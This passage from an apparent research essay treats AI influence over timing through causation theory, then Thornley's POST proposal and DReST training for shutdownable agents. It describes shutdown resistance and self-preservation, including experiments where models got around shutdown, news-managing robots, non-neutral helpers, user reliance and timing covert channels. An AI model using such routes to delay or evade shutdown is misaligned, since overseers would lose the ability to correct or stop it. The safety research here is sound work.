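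He allows for exceptions in which the same act both delays a death and causes it. For example, a massage might dislodge a blood clot that would have killed a patient within ten minutes, but start another process that kills the patient two hours later.

This account treats the AI's options under the delay rule differently. The AI caused the release if it passed a change on day 1 that would otherwise have gone out on day 3, but not if it held back a change that it could have passed on day 1. Yet its control over the date is the same in both cases. Whether the AI counts as a cause also depends on the baseline, because a release on day 2 is early compared with day 3 but late compared with day 1. Bennett was describing how people talk about causes, and his account may be right about that, but it is a poor measure of control.

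### Influence over whether, when and how

Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, treats hastening and delaying alike. He starts from the philosopher L. A. Paul's proposal that an event would have happened later, or not at all, without its cause. For example, if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, the bottle would have shattered slightly later without her throw, so her throw is a cause and Billy's isn't. Lewis replaces "later" with "at a different time", and Paul agrees with the change. Lewis also reports that Bennett himself later rejected the asymmetry between hastening and delaying.

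Lewis suggests a reason why people hesitate to call a delay a cause. Whatever delays an event often prevents an earlier version of it and thereby causes the later version, but people who assume they have to choose between "prevented" and "caused" choose "prevented".

Under his final definition, one event influences another if a substantial range of changes to the first would have led to changes in the second. The result is a pattern of dependence of "how, when, and whether upon how, when, and whether". Influence comes in degrees, depending on how many changes to the cause matter and how different their effects are. Under the delay rule, the AI's different choices lead to three different release dates, so the AI influences the release even though it never affects whether it happens.

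This approach also helps when two agents give the same instruction. In one of Lewis's examples, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers advance. They would obey the major if the orders differed, so only a change to the major's order would change what they do. Similarly, if an AI and a manager both schedule a release for day 2 and the system follows the manager, it might not be clear from the logs alone who controls the date, but changing one instruction at a time would reveal it.

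One objection is that almost everything slightly affects when an event happens. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner influenced the death. Lewis replies that we can ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. This works for everyday speech, but a measure needs an explicit threshold. Otherwise, if outcomes include the release time to the millisecond, any program that slightly slows the server counts as having some influence over the release.

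Lewis doubts there is a fixed boundary between delaying an event and replacing it with a different one. If he is right, there is no general answer to whether an AI postponed the day 1 release or prevented it and caused another on day 3. We can avoid this problem when measuring control by deciding in advance which results count as separate outcomes.

Influence over when something happens can also be as serious as influence over whether it happens. Everyone dies eventually, so nothing that causes a death changes whether the person ever dies. Lewis gives the example of the outlaw Ned Kelly, whose hanging caused his death even though he would otherwise have died later.

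### Was the event ever in doubt?

The asymmetry may depend more on how easily an event could have failed to happen than on when it happened. Once lightning struck in May, preventing a fire would have required stopping both the May and June storms from igniting the forest, whereas stopping the June storm would otherwise have been enough. The May lightning therefore made a fire harder to avoid as well as earlier. The April rain made a fire later and easier to avoid, because it removed the first of two chances for the forest to burn.

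The explanation also fits cases where the usual pattern doesn't hold. Suppose a manager learns that the release server will be down on day 3, and so releases a change on day 1 instead. The outage made the release happen earlier, but most people would say that the change went out in spite of the outage, which had made a release less certain by removing one possible date. Switching to an equally reliable server that works a minute faster changes the time of the release but not the chance of failure, and we would hardly call the switch a cause of the release.

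If this is right, people's judgements about causes depend mostly on whether an event was going to happen, even when the only visible difference is its date. Under the delay rule, an AI that approves a change on day 1 made the release more certain to happen if the automatic release on day 3 could have failed. If nothing could have stopped the automatic release, the AI only changed the date.

### Naming the effect precisely

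*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) resolves Bennett's example by distinguishing "there was a fire" from "there was a fire in June". Its model has one variable for the April rain, one for the storms, and one for whether the fire happens in May, in June or not at all. Without the rain, the fire would have been in May, so the rain is a cause of the June fire. For the rain to be a cause of there being a fire at all, there would have to be a pattern of storms in which the forest burns only if it rained in April, and there is no such pattern. If there are storms only in May, the rain prevents the fire. If there are storms only in June, the forest burns with or without the rain. The rain therefore caused the fire to be in June rather than May, but it didn't cause there to be a fire.

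The table applies the three accounts to an AI under the delay rule.

| Did the AI cause… | Passes on day 1 instead of holding | Holds until day 3 instead of passing on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **the release, for Bennett?** | Yes | No |
| **the release, for Lewis?** | Yes | Yes |
| **the release, for Halpern and Pearl?** | Only if the automatic release could have failed | No |
| **the release on that date, for Halpern and Pearl?** | Yes | Yes |

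Separating the last two rows is most useful to an investigator because it shows whether the AI affected the release itself or only its date.

Halpern and Pearl also argue that hastening or delaying an event can't be the basic test of causation. In their version of the rock-throwing case, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. Because the bottle is broken, Joe can't drink from it on Tuesday night. Suzy's throw caused this but didn't change when it happened, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle before Tuesday night anyway.

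The same thing can happen with a release. Suppose a customer checks on day 5 whether the new version is available. Under the delay rule, it will be available whatever the AI did. If the AI passed the change on day 1, the AI is part of the causal history of what the customer finds, but it had no control over what the customer finds. Control over timing can therefore disappear later in a process, and a measure based only on the final result will not detect it.

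### Crossing a threshold

Some effects build up gradually, so the action that causes them may come well before they appear. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) defines the primary cause of such an effect. In its example, the effect is that the core temperature of a nuclear power plant reaches at least 1,000 degrees. The temperature starts at −50 degrees and then changes as follows.

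| Time | Event | Temperature at that time | Rise per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 seconds** | A pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| **15 seconds** | The cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
| **20 seconds** | Someone measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| **26 seconds** | Someone repairs the pipe | 1,400 | 55 |

The temperature passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The last action before that is the radiation measurement, but it has no effect on the temperature. Khan and colleagues instead look for the action that created the conditions for the temperature to cross the threshold. Those conditions are a ruptured pipe and a failed cooling system. The cooling system fails after the pipe ruptures, so its failure is the primary cause.

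They check this by modifying the usual "but for" test, in which something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. They replace the cause with an action that does nothing. If the effect still happens, they find its new primary cause and replace that too, and so on. Here, one replacement is enough, because without the cooling failure the temperature would have been only 685 degrees when the repair stopped it rising.

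This account identifies a cause, but it doesn't show whether that cause affected whether the threshold was crossed or only when. Suppose the repair had come at 40 seconds. Without the cooling failure, the ruptured pipe alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees at 35 seconds. The cooling failure would then have made the core reach that temperature 13 seconds sooner, but the core would have reached it anyway. The cooling failure would still count as the primary cause, because the test would also remove the rupture. To tell the two effects apart, an investigator would have to stop after the first replacement and check whether the core still reaches 1,000 degrees and, if so, when.

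Khan and colleagues assume that actions happen one at a time, and they cover only conditions on a single continuously changing quantity. They don't yet deal with indirect causes of such effects, so under their definition the ruptured pipe has no causal role in the original timeline, even though it contributed to the heating.

### Faster code that does the same thing

In an Alignment Forum post on the concept of control, tsvibt (2022) comes close to saying that a change in speed isn't control at all. The post discusses how control passes along a chain. A general controls privates by giving orders to a commander, who gives orders to them. A programmer who changes how a function behaves controls what happens wherever other code uses it. But an optimiser that only makes code faster doesn't control what that code is used for, because the code still does the same things.

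tsvibt adds that this isn't entirely right, since people can use faster code in new ways and greater speed is itself an effect. But the post describes these effects as weak and of a specific kind.

That seems reasonable when nothing else depends on how long the code takes, but in many systems something does. Suppose a release process rejects any change whose tests take more than ten minutes. An AI that cuts the test time from twelve minutes to nine gets a change released that would have been rejected, even though every test gives the same result as before. An AI that controls only timing can also send messages by varying it, at up to 1.58 bits per change under the delay rule. An auditor who compares only the outputs of two programs would miss both effects.

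### When a delay decides the outcome

The distinction between when and whether also fails if the AI can repeat a delay without limit. If it can postpone a release by one day any number of times, each decision looks like control over timing, but together they amount to a veto. Protecting the release therefore requires a limit on the total delay, not just on the length of each one.

An outside deadline can turn a delay into prevention too. Suppose a change fixes a security hole that attackers will exploit on day 2. The AI under the delay rule can't stop the release, but it can stop the fix from arriving in time. If the outcomes are "fixed before the attack" and "not fixed before the attack", its empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1 bit. Any question about when something happens can be restated as whether it happens by a certain date, so an auditor has to know which dates matter.

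A delay also gives other events time to intervene. Suppose reviewers have a 10% chance each night of finding a flaw in a waiting change and withdrawing it for good. Otherwise the delay rule applies as before.

| When the AI passes the change | Probability that it goes out |
|---|---|
| **Day 1** | 1 |
| **Day 2** | 0.9 |
| **Day 3, or never** | 0.81 |

These are the same figures as for a discount factor of 0.9, which we can read as the chance that an opportunity survives another day. Here, though, the AI does change the probability of a release, because people can now stop a change while it waits. If the AI passes every change on day 1, they have no chance to find a flaw. The AI's empowerment over whether the change goes out is about 0.11 bits, although it still cannot block anything itself.

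## Can an agent be trained not to influence when it is shut down?

An AI that can keep postponing its own shutdown can in effect refuse it. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training AI agents to pursue their goals in every way except by influencing when they are shut down. The proposal is a safeguard in case the agents' goals turn out to be wrong.

The training would not take away any of an agent's options, so its potential control over the shutdown date would stay the same. The training is meant to change how much of that control the agent uses.

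### Why a tie rarely lasts

Theorems by Soares and colleagues (2015) and, later, Thornley imply that under mild conditions an agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 5 to both a one-day trajectory and a two-day trajectory, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to shutdown. If the second day becomes slightly more productive, the longer trajectory's value might rise to 5.01, so the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the value falls to 4.99 instead, the agent prefers the shorter trajectory and may seek shutdown. Only an exact tie prevents both, and almost any change in circumstances breaks a tie.

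*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a related theorem of Thornley's about how such an agent treats a shutdown button. Suppose the operators will press the button with probability 50%, and the agent can lower this to 20% or raise it to 80%. If the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, its expected value is 7 if it leaves the button alone, 8.8 if it lowers the probability and 5.2 if it raises it. It therefore lowers the probability to stay on. If we swap the two values, it raises the probability to get shut down.

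The theorem has six assumptions, most of them familiar from decision theory. One is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of its consequences. Thorstad objects that this assumption may fail once a person has asked the agent to shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes then has a reason not to tamper, and the request is also evidence that continuing could end badly. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

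This is a good objection to the claim that competent agents in general would resist being shut down. But it relies on the agent caring about what people want, and Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the agent doesn't.

### Preferences only within a length

Both theorems about timing assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Roughly, this means that whenever the agent lacks a preference between two options, any improvement to one of them creates a preference. Thornley suggests training agents to have incomplete preferences. For example, someone with incomplete preferences might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

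Thornley wants agents to satisfy a condition called "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. Under POST, an agent that cares only about paperclips would prefer a two-day trajectory with six paperclips to a two-day trajectory with five, but it would have no preference between a one-day trajectory with one paperclip and a two-day trajectory with a million. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

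Thornley considers the worry that such an agent would resist shutdown at random. He replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between fixed lengths, because each of its options is a lottery with at least a tiny chance of every length. An agent that gave a length zero probability could never come to believe in it later, whatever the evidence.

We need another principle to predict from POST how an agent will behave in these lotteries. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours. You wouldn't pay a dollar to change the odds. Thornley expects competent agents to follow the same principle, and proves that it implies neutrality when combined with a version of POST that covers lotteries. A neutral agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

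More precisely, let $X$ and $Y$ be two options that give positive probability to the same lengths. If the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$ given each length, and likes it more given at least one, then it always chooses $X$ over $Y$. This comparison does not depend on how probable each option makes each length.

In an invented example, an AI wants to review as many software changes as possible, and its operators will shut it down after either one day or two.

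| Option | Reviews if it runs one day | Reviews if it runs two days | Chance of two days | Expected reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Work at full speed** | 10 | 20 | 10% | 11 |
| **Work slowly** | 8 | 16 | 10% | 8.8 |
| **Delay shutdown, then work at full speed** | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

An AI that maximises expected reviews delays the shutdown. A neutral AI works at full speed, because delaying would mean one fewer review whether it runs for one day or two, and it gives no weight to the higher chance of a second day.

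Neutrality gives no verdict when one option is better for a short life and another for a long one. Suppose the AI could spend part of day 1 building a tool, which would give 6 reviews over one day or 26 over two. For such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses the option with the highest

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l) ,$$

where $X_l$ is what the option leads to given length $l$, and $u_l$ is the agent's utility function for that length. If a review counts equally at both lengths, the tool scores 32 against 30 for working at full speed, so the AI builds it. If training makes a review in a one-day life count nine times as much, the scores are 80 and 110, and it doesn't.

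Trainers can therefore make the agent plan as if it faced any fixed odds of shutdown. But because those odds are fixed, the agent wouldn't change its plans if it learned that a shutdown tonight had become much more likely.

### Changing the odds without paying

A neutral agent won't give anything up to change its shutdown date, but its actions may still change that date. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance and can work or steal.

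| | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down later | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | $1 | $101 | 1% |
| **Steal** | $2 | $102 | 99% |

Stealing pays a dollar more at either length, so the neutral agent steals, even though this lowers its expected total from $100 to $3. Stealing also changes the probability of an early shutdown by 98 percentage points. Measured by total variation distance, this is a very large influence on the shutdown date, but it is only a side effect of the agent's choice. Thornley replies that the operators can still shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

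An agent might also block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down.

A harder case is "managing the news", a problem that Soares and colleagues raised for other proposals. Suppose an agent has already secured $2, and a coin toss will reveal whether a last day of work would earn nothing or $3. The agent always gets the last day after bad news (nothing), but after good news ($3) it has an 80% chance of being shut down first. It can build a robot in advance that cuts this chance to 20%.

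Without the robot, the agent's average total given the longer life is $2.50. With the robot it is $3.33, because a larger share of the longer lives now have good news. Given the shorter life, the total is $2 either way. If the robot is free, a neutral agent builds it, which raises the agent's chance of getting the last day from 60% to 90%.

Thornley replies that commitments like this usually require the agent to give something up, and that people could notice the agent making them. Once the agent had received the news, it would again be unwilling to give anything up to resist shutdown. These factors make the problem less likely, but under Neutrality+ a big enough gain could still outweigh the loss.

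### Scoring usefulness and neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced two scores for testing whether training produces the intended preferences. For a policy $\pi$, let $L$ be the length of the trajectory and $C$ the reward the agent collects, such as the value of coins in a game. The scores are

$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_l \Pr(L=l \mid \pi) \log_2 \Pr(L=l \mid \pi) ,$$

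$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_l \Pr(L=l \mid \pi)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi(C \mid L=l)}{\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}(C \mid L=l)} .$$

The neutrality score is the entropy of the distribution over lengths. The usefulness score is the share of the attainable reward that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

In one small game, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down. If it presses a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. The table ignores the small discount on later coins.

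| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always press, take the 4** | 0 bits | 1 | 4 |
| **Press 90% of the time, take the best coin** | 0.47 bits | 1 | 3.8 |
| **Press half the time, take the best coin** | 1 bit | 1 | 3 |
| **Press half the time, always take the 2** | 1 bit | 0.75 | 2 |

The agent's actions completely determine the length in this game, so the neutrality score equals the mutual information between its actions and the length. An agent with a perfect score therefore varies its shutdown time as much as possible. This makes the score useful in training, where the agent has to choose a length. In deployment, a high score could mean that the agent was interfering with its shutdown at random.

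### Rewarding variety

The training method, called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories), gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. It works as follows:

1. Place the agent in the same situation many times in a row, without letting it see or remember which lengths it chose before.
2. Each time, divide the reward it collects by the most it could have collected at the length it chose.
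3. Multiply the result by $\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, $i$ is the number of the current attempt, $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and $k$ is the number of available lengths.

The exponent is the number of times the agent has already chosen a length minus the number expected if it chose all lengths equally often. Suppose there are two lengths and two attempts, $\lambda = 0.9$, and the agent always collects the best coin. It earns 1 on the first attempt. On the second, it earns 0.949 if it repeats its length and 1.054 if it switches. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.949 in total, and one that chooses between the lengths with equal probability averages 2.001. Deliberately alternating would earn 2.054, but the agent can't do that because it doesn't remember its first choice.

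Thornley and colleagues proved that when this scheme includes at least two attempts, any policy that maximizes expected reward also gets the highest possible scores for usefulness and neutrality.

### From gridworlds to language models

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on very simple agents in a single gridworld, a game played on a small grid of squares. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, but the test didn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new situations.

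Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural-network agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. In the latest results, the DReST agents had neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77 with two standard learning algorithms, while agents trained on an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents were 11% and 17% more useful than the ordinary agents on the test grids, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helped keep the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

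In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues also reported a neutrality score of 0.96 for a language model. According to a 7 October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, some of the earlier language-model results were partly due to the order of the answer options. The researchers reran the experiments on four larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering. Almost all of the randomness in the new results remains when the options stay in the same order.

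The training prompts asked a model to choose when it would shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. The more important test was whether the model would accept lower scores to change the odds of when it shut down. In one prompt, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a brief scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a later one, with a brief scoring 9. Spending time on a script would raise the chance of the later shutdown to 75% but lower the scores to 1 and 7. A model that maximises expected score would write the script, because it raises that score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model would not.

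The table compares models trained on the ordinary reward with models trained on DReST. The last column covers a follow-up test in which paying brought a smaller gain.

| Model | Neutrality score | Pays to change the odds | Pays when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| **Gemma 4 12B** | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| **Granite 4.2 8B** | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
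| **gpt-oss-20b** | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

All the models had usefulness scores of at least 0.99. DReST made every model less willing to pay to change the odds, even though the training never included such choices. On the main test, however, the models paid in at least about two-thirds of cases. They were more likely to refuse when the gain was small, whereas a neutral agent would refuse however large the gain. The models seem to have become more reluctant to influence their shutdown without becoming neutral about it.

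The researchers designed the small-gain test after noticing that DReST had more effect when less was at stake, so the test's results need independent confirmation. The prompts also only described a shutdown, without giving the models real tools for delaying one.

### Does choosing at random show a lack of preference?

By Thornley's definition, an agent that chooses at random between options lacks a preference between them. Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term for a pattern of choices, because behaviour is what matters for shutdown. But an agent may choose at random for other reasons. DReST rewards variety, so an agent might vary its choices in situations that resemble training and still act to stay on elsewhere.

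The definition can't settle this, but the test on changing the odds gives some evidence. gpt-oss-20b had a neutrality score of 0.88, close to the 0.90 that a perfectly random chooser would average because the test sampled only eight answers per prompt. The model still chose to pay to change the odds 75% of the time. Choosing randomly between lengths did not reliably lead it to refuse to pay, so it does not seem to follow the principle that Thornley expects competent agents to follow by default.

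*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also gives good evidence that DReST doesn't just make models' choices noisier. Extra noise would push the share of answers that choose to influence the shutdown towards 50%, but for Qwen3-14B the share fell below 50% on the small-gain test. The DReST models also still made sensible choices in related cases. They influenced the shutdown only 3–8% of the time when doing so lowered the expected score, and 95–100% of the time when it improved the work at one or both lengths without harming it at either.

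### Successors and users

A neutral agent might create other agents that resist shutdown. One of the researchers accepts, in a comment on the results, that POST doesn't guarantee against this, because an agent would create helpers if that served its goals at each trajectory length. Thornley points out that the agent could most easily make a helper by copying itself, and the copy would be neutral too. Training a capable helper that isn't neutral would be difficult, and people could watch for it. A neutral agent also wouldn't use extra resources to hide what it was doing just to avoid an early shutdown.

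This reply works better for agents that train their own helpers than for agents that use existing models. An agent that can start another developer's model doesn't need to train one, and that model may not be neutral. Operators would therefore have to restrict which models the agent can start.

An agent can also affect its shutdown through its user. Thornley says an agent resists shutdown if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it avoids one by satisfying the user. This distinction depends on human preferences, which is one reason Thornley thinks it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to resistance. Neutrality doesn't require the distinction, because a neutral agent won't give anything up to manipulate or satisfy the user just to stay on.

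But an agent may have other reasons to influence its user. In Oberman's model, an advisor that earns approval in every round can gain by building reliance, even if the number of rounds is fixed. A neutral advisor with the same reward would therefore still build reliance in a long enough session. If users who rely on it are less willing to switch it off, it delays its shutdown without trying to. An auditor who wants to limit influence over when the advisor is shut down would have to test for this effect separately.

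### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents less useful than they could be. In the coin game, an agent that presses the button half the time gets a perfect usefulness score but collects an average value of 3 instead of 4, and the loss grows if the later coin is worth more. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you are better off keeping the money whether or not you go to jail, but keeping it makes jail more likely. Thornley considers a similar case and replies that this reasoning fails only for someone who prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST agent has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths. This reply shows that the agent is consistent, but it doesn't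 help a user who would have wanted the agent to stay on and finish the job.

Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown otherwise. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88–95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut that rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

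Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. That suggests the models were partly confused about which instruction took priority. We can infer little from this result about an agent that understands the request and has a goal that shutdown would frustrate, which is the case POST is designed for.
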